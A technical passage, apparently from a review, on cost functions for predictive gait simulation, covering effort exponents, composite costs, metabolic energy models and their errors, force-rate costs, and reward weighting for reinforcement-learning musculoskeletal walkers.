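Suppose one muscle is four times as strong as another with the same lever and fibre length. Without weights, the strong muscle's activation is four times the weak one's at p = 2, twice at p = 3 and 1.17 times at p = 10. The strong muscle has four times the volume, so with volume weights the two activations are equal at every exponent. Volume weights therefore shift load from large muscles to small ones. At p = 1 the formula no longer applies, and the optimiser fully activates the muscle with the highest cᵢ/wᵢ before it uses the next.

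High exponents give an optimiser almost no signal to relax any muscle except the busiest. At p = 10, a muscle with an activation of 0.3 adds only 0.000006 to the sum.

### Eight costs for the same walk

Ackermann and van den Bogert tested exponents of 1, 2, 3 and 10, each with and without volume weights. Their two-dimensional body model had seven segments and 16 Hill-type muscles with elastic tendons. They used trajectory optimisation to find the gait that minimised each of the eight cost functions at 1.1 m/s. Each run took about 35 minutes.

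The gaits differed most at the knee. After the foot lands, a person's knee bends by about 20 degrees, and the vasti, the large muscles at the front of the thigh, keep it from collapsing. Each table cell shows the largest knee bend during stance, followed by the highest activation of the vasti.

| Weights | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1° / 0.10 | 42° / 0.55 | 33° / 0.42 | 26° / 0.30 |
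| Muscle volume | 1° / 0.10 | 1° / 0.08 | 4° / 0.10 | 20° / 0.26 |

The two costs with p = 1 and the volume-weighted costs with p = 2 and p = 3 produced a straight-legged walk. Ackermann and van den Bogert call them effort-like, because the energy a muscle uses depends roughly on how much of its tissue is active. These costs heavily penalize using the vasti, which a straight knee hardly needs. Walking this way made the landing hard, with high peaks in the ground force.

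The other four costs produced gaits that bent the knee by 20 degrees or more. Ackermann and van den Bogert call these costs fatigue-like, because a muscle's fatigue grows roughly with the cube of its activation, and the first muscle to tire limits the whole body. They conclude that avoiding fatigue may be one of the main principles of human gait.

A more cautious reading is that high exponents produced the most human-like knee bend. Minimizing unweighted squared activation, a common choice, produced about twice as much knee bend as in people. Both costs with p = 10 came close to the human value, and volume weighting made little difference at that exponent.

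The optimiser may also have missed better solutions. The researchers started it from two different guesses and kept the result with the lower objective value. At p = 1 and p = 10 the two guesses led to clearly different gaits, so these results, which look the best, are also among the least certain. Optimal control studies of this kind can also get the forces wrong even when the knee is right. *Optimal Control Based Stiffness Identification of an Ankle-Foot Orthosis* reports that peak ground forces in these simulations were about twice those of healthy walking.

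The body model also affects how much the knee bends. Ackermann and van den Bogert's model had rigid feet, and in the 2022 toe-joint study described earlier, freeing the toes made the knee bend more with the same cost function. A straight knee alone therefore does not show that the exponent is wrong.

Anderson and Pandy's 2001 simulation minimised energy and produced a realistic walk, which seemed to show that minimising energy was enough. But Ackermann and van den Bogert point out that the simulation's starting posture came from human recordings and already had a clearly bent knee, so the optimiser could not have found a straight-legged gait.

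### Combining several costs

Denayer and colleagues report that 90% of papers with a cost function add up several terms, each multiplied by a weight. An influential example comes from Falisse, Serrancolí and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid predictive simulations with complex musculoskeletal models*, who simulated a three-dimensional body with 92 muscles. Their cost per unit distance is

J = (1/d) ∫ ( w₁‖Ė‖² + w₂‖a‖² + w₃‖q̈‖² + w₄‖T_p‖² + w₅‖e‖² ) dt

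where d is the distance travelled and ‖…‖² is the sum of the squares of all the elements in a list. The lists contain the metabolic rate of each muscle (Ė), the activations (a), the joint accelerations of the legs and trunk (q̈), the passive joint torques (T_p) and the commands to the eight motors in the arms (e). The terms have different units, so the size of a weight does not show how important its term is.

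The first term sums the squares of each muscle's metabolic rate, so it does not equal the body's energy use. Two muscles that use 50 W each contribute 5,000, while two that use 80 W and 20 W contribute 6,800, although both pairs use 100 W. Squaring spreads the work over more muscles, as it does with activation.

Falisse and colleagues found the weights by hand, trying many combinations until the body walked like a person at 1.33 m/s, the preferred speed of their one human subject. They then changed one term at a time.

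| Change to the cost | Effect on the gait |
|---|---|
| Metabolic rate not squared | Exaggerated trunk sway, wider steps, more knee bend |
| Metabolic term removed | More trunk sway, wider steps, more knee bend |
| Activation term removed | Unrealistically high activation in several muscles |
| Weight on joint accelerations lowered | Less smooth motion, and trouble for the optimiser in finding a solution |
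| Passive torque term removed | Overextended knee |

The trunk sway probably reduces effort because leaning over the supporting leg lowers the torque that the hip muscles must produce. The same study also found this sway when it weakened the hip muscles. Tests on two-dimensional models can't reveal the problem because those models can't sway sideways. Falisse and colleagues therefore doubt that the good results of activation-only costs in two dimensions carry over to three.

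The chosen effort cost gave a cost of transport of 3.55 J/kg/m, within the measured range of 3.35 ± 0.25, but the knee stayed too straight in mid-stance and the ankle extended too little at push-off. The two changes to the metabolic term bent the knee more but made the trunk sway, so the final weights were a compromise between a straight knee and a swaying trunk.

Veerkamp, Waterval and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating cost function criteria in predicting healthy gait*, chose their weights more systematically. They simulated a two-dimensional body with 18 muscles, controlled by simulated reflexes. They first minimised four criteria separately: cost of transport, squared activation, head acceleration and the rate at which the ground force changes. Each criterion alone gave an average R² between 0.37 and 0.56 when simulated curves were compared with recorded ones, where 1 is a perfect match.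 Starting with the best criterion, they then added the others one by one, trying five weights for each and keeping the weight that matched the recordings best. They also tuned a penalty on knee overextension. The final combination reached 0.72, close to the best that this body and controller could achieve when optimised directly to follow the recordings.

Another method is to run one optimisation inside another. Denayer and colleagues describe studies in which an inner loop finds the gait that minimises a weighted sum of terms, and an outer loop adjusts the weights until that gait matches human data. Other researchers rescale every term to run from 0 to 1, so that the weights reflect the terms' relative importance, and then minimise the largest weighted term instead of the sum.

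### What people minimise

Simulations can show that a cost produces a human-like gait, but not that people minimise it. Energy use and muscle activation usually rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell from ordinary walking which one matters. McDonald, Cusumano and colleagues (2022), in *Humans trade off whole-body energy cost to avoid overburdening muscles while walking*, designed a choice in which the two conflict.

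Ten healthy adults chose between two ways of walking on a treadmill at the same speed. They could walk on the level in a crouch, under a virtual ceiling at 93% of their height, or walk upright up a slope. Crouching loads a few muscles heavily, especially at the front of the thigh, while walking uphill spreads the work across more muscles but uses more energy. The participants tried both, then walked for five minutes in the way they preferred. They did this at five gradients from 0 to 24%.

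All ten people preferred the slope at gradients up to 12%. At 18%, seven still did, and at 24% all of them crouched. Eight people had usable muscle recordings. For seven of these eight, the steepest slope they accepted required more energy than crouching but less muscle activation. On average, crouching would have cut these seven people's metabolic power by 19% but raised their mean squared activation by 66%.

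The result is good evidence against energy as the only criterion, but it does not identify the right exponent. Crouching also raised volume-weighted activation at p = 1 by 23%, so both effort-like and fatigue-like costs fit the participants' choices. McDonald and colleagues also consider the possibility that people try to save energy but judge it from muscle activation, which would have misled the participants here.

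The activation measure may exaggerate the difference because it gives each muscle's activity as a multiple of its activity in level walking, not as a share of its maximum. A muscle that went from 2% to 10% of its maximum would count as 5, and one that went from 20% to 40% would count as 2, although the second would be working harder.

Energy still matters, since the participants switched to crouching, which saved them energy, once the slope had lost its advantage in activation. In *Humans Optimize Ground Contact Time and Leg Stiffness*, all but one of the trained runners were within 5% of their lowest possible metabolic cost. The review *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* reports that the pace runners say they could hold comfortably for an hour matches the speed at which they use the least energy per distance. *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking*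 adds a cost for time to the energy cost, and the combined cost predicts how people speed up and slow down over a whole walk.

Most of this evidence concerns general features of gait, such as speed and contact time. Ackermann and van den Bogert had already suggested that energy might determine these features but not joint angles or how muscles divide the work. That would explain why energy predicts human speeds well but produces poor knee motion in simulations.

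Miller, Umberger and Caldwell (2011) compared three criteria for running on a two-dimensional body with 18 muscles in *Optimality Criteria for Human Running Investigated by Forward Dynamics Simulations*. They had expected the cost of transport to give the most realistic result. The table compares the simulations with 12 women who ran at about 3.8 m/s and used 4.2 J/kg/m. Errors are in standard deviations of the human data.

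| What the simulation minimised | Error in joint angles and ground forces | Cost of transport (J/kg/m) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared activation | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Squared cost of transport | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Squared muscle stress | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Difference from the recordings | 1.1 | 9.8 |

Activation ranked first, but by too small a margin to settle the choice, and all three criteria gave an energy use within the normal human range. The simulation that followed the recordings matched the movement best but used more than twice as much energy as the runners because opposing muscles worked against each other, which shows that a simulation can produce realistic movement with unrealistic muscle use.

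Other features of running, such as how the foot lands, also depend on the cost function. *Optimal footfall patterns for cost minimization in running* (Miller and Hamill, 2015) tested 44 cost functions on a simulated runner in shoes, and 57% of them made the runner land on its heel.

### Whether tuned weights contain the answer

When a modeller tunes the weights until the gait looks human, the resemblance is unsurprising under the conditions used for tuning. Veerkamp and colleagues' R² of 0.72 compares the gait with the recordings they used to choose the weights, so it measures how well the cost can fit human walking, not how well it predicts it.

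The weights can be defended because they are few and the modeller can keep them fixed in new conditions. Falisse and colleagues did this with their five weights. When they raised the speed, the model changed from walking to running at 2.23 m/s, slightly above the human range of 1.89 to 2.16 m/s. Weak hip muscles made the model sway and swing its legs outwards, as some patients do, and a prosthetic lower leg gave ankle torques like those measured in amputees. None of these gaits had influenced the choice of weights.

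Kiss, Waterval and colleagues (2024), in *Minimization of metabolic cost of transport predicts changes in gait mechanics*, applied a similar test to a brace that supports weak calf muscles. They took the weights in their cost function from an earlier study but raised the one on cost of transport, the term they wanted to investigate. As the brace became stiffer, the simulated joint angles, torques and powers changed at rates within 1.2 standard deviations of the average for 24 patients. The test was lenient because the patients varied widely.

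Counting the weights also understates the modeller's freedom, because the modeller chooses the terms, the exponents and the body too. Falisse and colleagues judged realism by eye, and they concede that other weights or terms might work equally well and that the nervous system need not minimise their cost. Human data can also enter through the starting posture, as in Anderson and Pandy's walk and in the simulations by Miller and colleagues, whose runners started from the average human posture at landing.

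The composite cost fails on a harder test, which is to predict the results of McDonald and colleagues' experiment. Afschrift, Kistemaker and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking the predictive capability of human gait simulations* that, with weights hand-tuned at 1.3 m/s, crouching had a lower composite cost than walking on any slope from 6 to 24%, whereas the participants had all preferred the gentler slopes to crouching.

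A wrong cost function can also lead to wrong conclusions about the body. *Estimating the contribution of musculoskeletal impairments to altered gait kinematics in children* (Van Den Bosch, D'Hondt and colleagues, 2025) reused the composite cost, rescaled for body size, to simulate eight young people with cerebral palsy. Weak muscles, shortened muscles and deformed bones explained on average only 17% of the difference from their recorded gaits. The paper suggests that impaired control and features missing from the model account for much of the rest. A cost function that does not describe how these patients walk would also leave some of the difference unexplained.

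A modeller can reduce the problem by tuning the weights on one condition, then keeping them fixed and reporting how the gait changes in others. The most useful conditions are those for which the candidate costs predict different gaits, such as walking on a slope compared with walking in a crouch. If every candidate predicts the same gait, a good match does little to show which cost is right.

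## Charging for metabolic energy, and the errors an optimiser can profit from

In the laboratory, researchers measure a person's metabolic energy use from the oxygen they breathe in and the carbon dioxide they breathe out. In a simulation, a formula has to estimate it from the state of each muscle. If the formula underestimates the energy that some muscle action uses, an optimiser will find a gait that relies on that action too much.

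### From muscle state to energy use

Chemical energy leaves a muscle as heat or as mechanical work, so a muscle uses energy at the rate

Ė = activation heat + maintenance heat + shortening or lengthening heat + work

with every term in watts. Activation heat comes mostly from pumping away the calcium that switches the fibres on. According to Barclay and Curtin (2023), in *Advances in understanding the energetics of muscle contraction*, activation takes 25 to 45% of the energy when a muscle pulls without changing length. Maintenance heat comes from the filaments, which keep gripping and releasing each other even when the muscle only holds a load. Shortening makes them cycle faster and adds more heat. The work term is the force of the fibres times their shortening speed.

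Two widely used models follow this scheme, one by Bhargava, Pandy and Anderson (2004) and one by Umberger, Gerritsen and Martin (2003), which Umberger revised in 2010. OpenSim's documentation lists the equations of its Umberger model. With the default settings, the heat per kilogram of muscle is:

- activation and maintenance: 1.5 · [25 + 128 (1 − s)] · A^0.6
- shortening: 1.5 · [250 s + 153 (1 − s)] · |V| · A²
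- lengthening: 1.5 · 1000 · V · A

Here s is the share of active fibres that are slow, and V is the fibre speed as a fraction of the maximum, as before. A equals the excitation while the muscle is switching on, and otherwise the average of excitation and activation. The factor 1.5 applies to aerobic exercise. Beyond the optimal fibre length, part of the heat falls along with the force-length curve.

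The Bhargava model calculates activation heat and maintenance heat separately. It also recruits slow fibres, which use less energy, before fast ones. OpenSim's Umberger model recruits fibres in the same order by default.

Margaria's rule (1968) is much simpler because it counts only work:

E = W⁺ / 0.25 + W⁻ / 1.2

W⁺ is the work the fibres do while shortening, and W⁻ is the work they absorb while being stretched. Each joule of positive work adds 4 J to the estimated metabolic energy, and each joule absorbed adds 0.83 J. Holding a load motionless adds nothing, as with the penalties on mechanical power described earlier.

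OpenSim estimates muscle mass from strength and fibre length, which gives 2.1 kg for the 5,000 N knee muscle with 10 cm fibres. Suppose this muscle has a maximum speed of 1 m/s and equal numbers of slow and fast fibres. At full activation and one fifth of its maximum speed, the Umberger model gives 283 W of activation and maintenance heat and 128 W of shortening heat. MuJoCo's force-velocity curve gives a force of 3,200 N, so the muscle does work at a rate of 640 W. It uses 1,051 W in total and turns 61% of it into work. A more strongly curved force-velocity relation, closer to that of real muscle, would lower this to about 52%.

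The exponent 0.6 also affects how muscles share a load. If the fibre mix stays constant, two muscles at half activation produce 1.32 times as much activation and maintenance heat as one equal muscle at full activation. Minimising this heat would load a few muscles fully, whereas minimising squared activation spreads the load. If slow fibres are recruited first, the ratio drops to 0.93, so this one setting in the energy model can reverse which pattern produces less heat.

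The metabolic cost has an advantage over activation costs when a modeller scales up muscle strength, because part of it does not vanish. Multiplying every force by five, as Li and colleagues did for their jumps, cuts squared activation to 1/25 of its value for the same movement. In the Umberger model, a muscle five times as strong is also five times as heavy, so at a fifth of the activation it produces 1.9 times as much activation and maintenance heat as before.

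Energy models give widely different estimates for the same activity. *Using physiologically based models to predict in vivo skeletal muscle energetics* (Konno, Lichtwark and Dick, 2025) cites a comparison in which models estimated the metabolic cost of walking at anywhere from 2.45 to 7.15 J/kg/m. The measured cost was 3.35 J/kg/m.

### A benchmark across walking conditions

A modeller can tune the rest of a simulation until its energy cost matches the measured cost of ordinary walking, so a match is weak evidence that the energy model is right. Afschrift and colleagues therefore tested one simulation in many conditions without changing its settings. Their three-dimensional body model had 31 degrees of freedom, 92 muscles with compliant tendons, and eight motors that moved the arms. They used trajectory optimisation with the Bhargava model and the hand-tuned composite cost described in the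 previous section.

The simulations reproduced the conditions of nine published experiments. The simulated body walked at different speeds, uphill and downhill, in a crouch, and with mass added at points from the feet to the trunk. Because the laboratories had treated resting energy differently, Afschrift and colleagues compared changes in energy use, mostly relative to level walking at about 1.1 m/s.

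The table compares the simulated changes with the measured ones. R² measures how closely the two vary together, and the percentage shows how much too large or too small the simulated changes were. For the last column, the researchers recalculated the energy use of the same simulated gaits with Margaria's rule.

| Condition varied | Stride frequency | Metabolic power, Bhargava model | Metabolic power, Margaria's rule |
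|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | R² 0.99, 10% too large | R² 0.92, 10% too small | R² 0.90, 100% too large |
| Added mass | R² 0.99, 30% too small | R² 0.81, 21% too small | R² 0.83, 23% too large |
| Slope | R² 0.03, 90% too small | R² 0.93, 27% too small | R² 0.95, 48% too large |

The simulation predicted stride frequency well when speed changed but hardly adjusted it on slopes. Its joint angles were reasonable between 0.7 and 1.6 m/s. From 1.8 m/s, the simulated body began to run, whereas the participants were told to walk at speeds up to 2 m/s, so the comparison is less fair at high speeds.

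For crouched and uphill walking, the simulation matched the measured rise in muscle activation reasonably well but substantially underestimated the rise in metabolic power. This suggests that the simulation's energy estimate is less accurate than its activations.

### Work that is too cheap

Afschrift and colleagues then tested the energy model on single muscles. They fully activated each of the 92 muscles at its optimal length, let it shorten at different speeds, and calculated its efficiency by dividing the work by the energy used. The muscles' peak efficiencies averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. Experiments on small bundles of muscle fibres give maximum values of 0.2 to 0.3.

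At the simulated efficiency of 0.58, a joule of positive work takes 1.7 J of metabolic energy instead of the real 4 J. Suppose one gait needs 10 J more positive work per step than another but saves 25 J of heat because the muscles hold less force. In the simulation, the extra work takes 17 J, so the optimiser chooses this gait. In reality it would take 40 J, and the other gait would use less energy. An optimiser that minimises metabolic energy therefore uses too much positive work.

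The underestimate of metabolic energy is most visible on slopes because walking uphill requires work against gravity. For the simulated 62 kg body, walking up a 12% gradient at 1.1 m/s requires about 80 W of mechanical power, which takes 319 W of chemical power at an efficiency of 0.25 but only 137 W at 0.58.

One likely cause of the high efficiency is that the model may leave out recovery heat, which is released when the body rebuilds ATP, the molecule that powers muscles. This rebuilding is only 50 to 60% efficient. Multiplying 0.58 by this range gives 0.29 to 0.35, much closer to the measured values. Konno and colleagues include this loss in their own model by adding one joule of recovery heat for every joule the muscle uses directly.

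The measured values are also uncertain. A common estimate of 0.22 to 0.23 comes from cycling and assumes that the leg muscles never absorb work. Afschrift and colleagues cite a recent simulation in which they did absorb work, so the standard calculation gave 0.17 when the muscles' actual efficiency was 0.28. They conclude that the true maximum may be slightly above 0.25 but 0.58 is implausible.

When the efficiency of positive work was corrected to 0.25, the simulations overestimated metabolic power by 84%, which exposed a second error. Margaria's rule should underestimate metabolic power because it ignores the energy used to hold a force, so the simulated fibres must have been doing too much work. Before the correction, the two errors had roughly cancelled out in level walking. Koelewijn and colleagues had found a similar pattern with muscle forces calculated from recorded movement, so it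 does not depend on the optimiser's choice of gait.

Energy losses elsewhere in the body model explain some of the excess work. Over a full stride on level ground, the net work of the muscles must equal the energy that the rest of the model dissipates. At 1.3 m/s, the fibres produced 101 J per stride and absorbed 56 J, a net 45 J. The ground contact dissipated 30 J and the joint dampers 17 J, which roughly matches the net work. Experiments suggest that people lose only about 8 J in the impact of the foot and 10 J in soft tissue, 29 J less than the model. Supplying that extra 29 J takes about 118 J of metabolic energy at an efficiency of 0.25. Without it, Margaria's rule would give a cost of transport of 3.7 J/kg/m instead of 5.0, close to the measured 3.0 to 3.5.

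However, a stiffer contact model that halved the energy lost at the ground to 15 J made the muscles do more work, and the cost of transport rose to 6.5 J/kg/m. The optimiser found a different gait for the new ground, so correcting one loss does not simply lower the total by the same amount.

Afschrift and colleagues also repeated the optimisation with Margaria's rule in the cost function in place of the Bhargava model. The simulated body then used a realistic amount of energy across walking speeds, so the higher energy penalty reduced the excess work. But its stride frequency and joint torques no longer resembled those of people. The researchers take this as evidence that the main fault is in the model of the body, and that no change to the cost function is likely to give both realistic movement and realistic muscle work.

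The test result could have other explanations. Margaria's rule assigns no metabolic energy to holding a force, which can itself distort a gait. The weights were also tuned with the Bhargava model. Because the cost function squares each muscle's metabolic rate, changing the energy model altered the balance between its terms as well as the energy assigned to work.

### Tendon stiffness and the energy bill

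Tendons affect metabolic cost because they can do work that the fibres would otherwise have to do. Uchida, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *Stretching Your Energetic Budget*, calculated the energy use of ten distance runners from their recorded movements at 2 to 5 m/s, and varied how far the tendons stretched at maximum muscle force. The whole body used the least energy when this stretch was 2 to 3%. At 2 m/s, the soleus used less energy with stretchy tendons because its fibres barely had to shorten, but the other main calf muscle, the gastrocnemius, used less with stiff tendons because its fibres stayed near their optimal length.

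In *Insights into muscle metabolic energetics*, Luis and colleagues (2024) found that a stretchier Achilles tendon also lowered the peak in energy use at push-off in simulated walking and made the simulated fibre lengths agree better with ultrasound images. Afschrift and colleagues suspect that the Achilles tendon in their model is too stiff, which would be another source of excess muscle work.

Rigid tendons, as in MuJoCo, are the extreme case. The compliant tendon from the earlier example stores 25 J and returns it. With a rigid tendon, the fibres have to absorb those 25 J and produce them again, which takes about 121 J of metabolic energy under Margaria's rule. A metabolic cost on such a body therefore penalises running and hopping too heavily, and may favour a stiff, flat gait for a reason that does not apply to people.

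### Muscles that gain energy by lengthening

An active muscle absorbs mechanical work when it is stretched, as the thigh muscles do when they control the bend of the knee after landing. If a modeller adds up the heat and work leaving the fibres, the absorbed work counts as negative and reduces the total. In a fast stretch, the work absorbed can exceed the heat released, and the total becomes negative, as if the muscle were gaining energy.

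The knee muscle from the first example shows how much the result depends on the model version. Suppose the muscle is fully active and is stretched at one fifth of its maximum speed, pulling with 6,000 N and absorbing 1,200 W.

| Version of the Umberger model | Heat | Work counted | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, absorbed work subtracted | 919 W | −1,200 W | −281 W |
| 2010, absorbed work ignored and less lengthening heat | 331 W | 0 W | 331 W |
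| OpenSim's default, 2003 version with a floor at zero | 1,200 W | −1,200 W | 0 W |

An optimiser can exploit the first version because one muscle's negative energy use offsets the energy other muscles use. A gait that repeatedly stretches active muscles would appear to recover chemical energy. Uchida and colleagues point to experiments showing that stretching a muscle does not reverse its chemistry, and that most of the absorbed energy eventually becomes heat. They therefore kept the subtraction but raised the heat when needed to keep each muscle's energy use from falling below zero.

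This is now the default in OpenSim's metabolic probes, the components that calculate energy use during a simulation. The Umberger and Bhargava probes each have one setting that includes negative work and another that forbids negative total power. The Umberger probe in OpenSim 3.2 had neither setting, so energy figures from older simulations may follow different rules.

Anyone who copies the Umberger equations from OpenSim's documentation into another simulator should check the signs. The documentation defines positive fibre speed as lengthening, and the formulas are correct under that definition. But the conditions next to them are reversed and assign the shortening formula to positive speeds. Code that follows these conditions would calculate negative shortening heat.

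The floor at zero stops muscles from gaining metabolic energy, but they can still absorb work while using almost none. In the example above, once the total has reached zero, activating the lengthening muscle more strongly uses no more energy. Afschrift and colleagues' energy model has a similar problem. In their single-muscle tests, muscles absorbed an average of 14,000 J for each joule of metabolic energy used, so absorbing a joule took less than a ten-thousandth of a joule, compared with 0.83 J under Margaria's rule. A body with such muscles can brake hard using almost no metabolic energy. It uses energy mainly for the positive work that replaces what braking removed, and the modelled energy use for that work is also too low. An activation term in the cost function limits this, because it penalises a braking muscle as much as a shortening one.

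### The missing price of rapid force

Switching a muscle on and off quickly also uses energy, and standard metabolic models barely account for it. In *The high energetic cost of rapid force development*, Van der Zee and Kuo (2021) asked nine people to push rhythmically against a locked machine with both knees. The torque rose and fell between 0 and 22 N·m, roughly 10% of the muscles' maximum, with the same average at every frequency. As the frequency increased from 0.5 to 2.5 cycles per second, the participants' energy use above rest rose from 10.5 to 46.8 W.

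The knees did not move, but the fibres did some work by stretching the tendons, and the researchers estimated this work from ultrasound images. At the highest frequency, they attributed 20.1 W to this work, 7.8 W to the average force and the remaining 18.9 W to the rate at which force rose. The energy used per contraction increased in proportion to this rate. Faster rhythms also contain more contractions per second, so the metabolic power attributed to force rate grows with the square of the frequency.

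Van der Zee and Kuo's explanation for the force-rate cost is that force lags behind calcium, so to raise force quickly a muscle has to release more calcium and then pump it all back. In the simulations in van der Zee (2023), *Mechanics and Energetics of Force Production in Muscle*, calcium transport also accounted for most of this cost. Hill-type models have an activation lag but no further delay between calcium and force. When van der Zee and Kuo simulated their experiment with OpenSim's energy model, it predicted a rise in metabolic power of 2.4 W, about 7% of the measured rise.

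Part of the gap may come from other flaws in that energy model. Konno and colleagues simulated the same experiment and two others with a refined Hill-type model that has no term for force rate. The model captured how energy use changed across conditions but tended to underestimate the amount used.

Muralidhar, Heitman and colleagues (2025), in *Metabolic energy expenditure for time-varying isometric forces*, separated force from force rate more directly. Eleven people pushed on a plate with one leg in 297 trials that varied the average force, the size of the swings, and the times the force took to rise and fall. The best fit was

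Ė = a₀ + a₁ F^1.36 + a₂ (rate of rise)^2.5 + a₃ (rate of fall)^2.5

with a₃ about three times a₂, so lowering the force cost more than raising it. This fits the idea that pumping calcium away uses the energy. Yet the force-rate terms reduced the error on trials left out of the fit by only 5%, and the participants did not follow the prescribed rise and fall times closely. The experiment supports a cost for force rate but does not determine its size precisely.

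If a model ignores the metabolic energy needed to produce force rapidly, an optimiser has no metabolic reason to avoid jitter or hard impacts. Srinivasan and Ruina (2006) reduced the body to a point mass on two massless legs that can change length, and searched for the gaits that need the least mechanical work. The search found both walking and running, but the legs pushed in instantaneous bursts of infinite force. Longer pushes would waste work, because the back leg would push the body forward while the front leg pushed it backward.

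Rebula and Kuo (2015), in *The Cost of Leg Forces in Bipedal Locomotion*, added a cost for force to this model:

J = (1 − α) J_work + α J_force

Different versions of J_force penalised either the size of the leg force or its first or second derivative over time. Penalising the size lowered the peaks but left abrupt jumps at the start and end of each step. Penalising the derivatives gave the rounded forces of human gait. With the second derivative squared and a suitable α, the vertical ground force matched human recordings with an R² of 0.96 for walking at 1.25 m/s and 0.92 for running at 5 m/s. Minimising work alone gave −0.79 and −12, where a negative value means a worse fit than a flat line at the average force.

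Rebula and Kuo chose α to match the recordings, so the high R² does not confirm the size of the cost. *An inelastic quadrupedal model discovers four-beat walking, two-beat running, and pseudo-elastic actuation* (Polet and Bertram, 2019) uses a similar four-legged model. Its ground force had two peaks at every penalty tried, but the height of the peaks depended on the penalty. The two-peaked shape can therefore count as a prediction, but the peak height is not one if the penalty was adjusted to fit it. *Elastic energy savings and active energy cost in a simple model* (Schroeder and Kuo, 2021) attributes 32% of the energy cost in a running model to force rate and the rest to work. Without the force-rate cost, the model again ran with overly abrupt forces.

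Muscle-driven bodies cannot push in instantaneous bursts, because activation takes about 33 ms to rise. They can still land on a straight leg and let the skeleton take the impact. Rebula and Kuo observed informally that people can easily walk this way when asked, so the limits of muscle do not explain why they normally don't. People may avoid it because of the energy it uses, or because hard landings hurt.

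In either case, a gait simulation usually needs a separate term for rapid force. Kiss and colleagues minimised the energy use given by Uchida and colleagues' model but added a penalty on how fast the ground force changes. The penalty on abrupt commands in Schumacher and colleagues' robot study had a similar effect on jitter. *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements* (2021) proposes a formula that prices the muscles directly:

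E = c_W W + c_f Ḟ

where W is the positive work in a movement, Ḟ is the size of the force rate, and c_W and c_f are the prices of each. A penalty on ground force acts only on the feet, whereas this formula would also discourage rapid twitching of the arms or of a leg in swing.

A strange result from a simplified cost isn't always an error. Srinivasan and Ruina's model also predicted a third gait, in which the body vaults over a stiff leg as in walking, then follows a ballistic path as in running. Usherwood (*Inverted pendular running*, 2010) found that pheasants and guineafowl use a version of this gait at close to the predicted speeds and step lengths, although the birds always keep a foot on the ground.

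## Weighting the cost so that it changes the gait

After choosing a formula for effort or metabolic energy, a modeller must decide how much weight to give it. In trajectory optimisation, a bad weight still produces a walk, though an odd one, because every solution must meet the required speed and repeat its cycle. In RL, speed is usually just another term in the reward, so the policy can sacrifice it if the effort penalty is too large. A heavy effort weight at the start of training often leads the policy to stand still, while a light one leads to a wasteful walk because saving effort adds almost nothing to the reward.

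### How standing still becomes the better deal

In their 2023 walking study, Schumacher and colleagues rewarded speed with

r_vel = exp(−(v − 1.2)²) below 1.2 m/s, and 1 at any higher speed

where v is the forward speed in m/s. A body that stands still earns exp(−1.44), or 0.24, at every step. Walking at the target speed earns only 0.76 more, so standing pays better as soon as the extra effort of walking costs more than that.

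Suppose the penalty is a weight times the average cubed activation of all muscles. The table shows the reward per step for three behaviours. The economical walk's effort is within the range of the trained walkers in the study, and the other two efforts are assumed.

| Behaviour | Average cubed activation | Reward at weight 1 | Reward at weight 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.002 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
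| Clumsy walk at 1.2 m/s | 0.064 | 0.94 | −0.92 |
| Economical walk at 1.2 m/s | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

A fixed weight has to suit the policy both early and late in training. At a weight of 30, the economical walk scores highest of the three, but a policy normally finds the clumsy walk first, and standing scores higher than the clumsy walk at any weight above about 12. At a weight of 1, the body walks, but refining the clumsy walk into the economical one raises the reward by only 0.05 per step, about as much as correcting a speed that is 0.22 m/s too low.

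Falling makes the early phase harder still. Standing for a full 1,000-step episode earns a total reward of about 237, while walking at full speed and falling at step 200 earns 200. RL algorithms usually discount later rewards, which favours walking. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a walker matches the return from standing if it stays up for 27 steps. The first movements still earn little, since speeding up from 0 to 0.1 m/s adds only 0.06 to the reward per step.

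A narrower reward curve, such as exp(−8(v − 1.2)²), gives almost no reward for standing still. But it also gives almost none for moving at 0.1 m/s, so an untrained policy gets almost no signal that moving forward helps.

The right weight also depends on how many muscles the body has. *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation* (2026) uses a common effort term, the sum of squared activations over all muscles. If every muscle has an activation of 0.2, this sum is 0.72 for a body with 18 muscles and 3.6 for one with 90. A weight that works on the small body may therefore keep the large one from moving. Averaging over muscles instead of summing removes this effect.

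Simulated arms have the same problem. In a button-pressing task, *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025) reports that lowering the effort weight step by step took the model from pressing one button to hitting several. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) found that a high enough weight suppressed erratic movements, such as pressing with the back of the hand, but warns that a higher one may discourage movement altogether.

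### A reward for speed, effort and pain

The final figures of the walking study appear in its journal version, by Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2025), *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking*. The researchers trained four bodies with one reward:

r = r_vel − c_effort − c_pain

c_effort = α Σ a³ + w₁ · mean (u − u_prev)² + w₂ N

c_pain = w₃ Σ τ_stop + w₄ · max(0, F/W − 1.2)

The symbols have these meanings:

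- α is the effort weight, which changes during training.
- a is the activation of a muscle, u its excitation and u_prev its excitation at the previous step.
- N is the number of muscles with an activation above 0.15.
- τ_stop is the torque from a joint stop.
- F is the vertical ground force on both feet and W is body weight.

The speed reward stays flat above 1.2 m/s, so going faster takes more effort for no extra reward. The pain terms discourage gaits such as those with an over-extended knee. In theory, minimising cubed activation should already keep activation low in most muscles, but in practice the researchers also needed the count N.

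They searched for the values of w₁ to w₄ that brought the simulated gaits closest to human recordings, and used the same values for all four bodies. Schumacher (2025) notes in the dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Systems* that the search left out only the muscle effort term. Human data therefore shaped the reward, although no policy was trained to follow a recording.

The published weight w₂ is 1.579, so under the printed formula a single muscle above 15% activation would cancel the whole speed reward. The published threshold for good performance is a return of 1,000, which a reward of at most 1 per step cannot exceed in 1,000 steps. The training code presumably scales these terms differently. A reimplementation would do better to set the threshold as a share of the best possible return.

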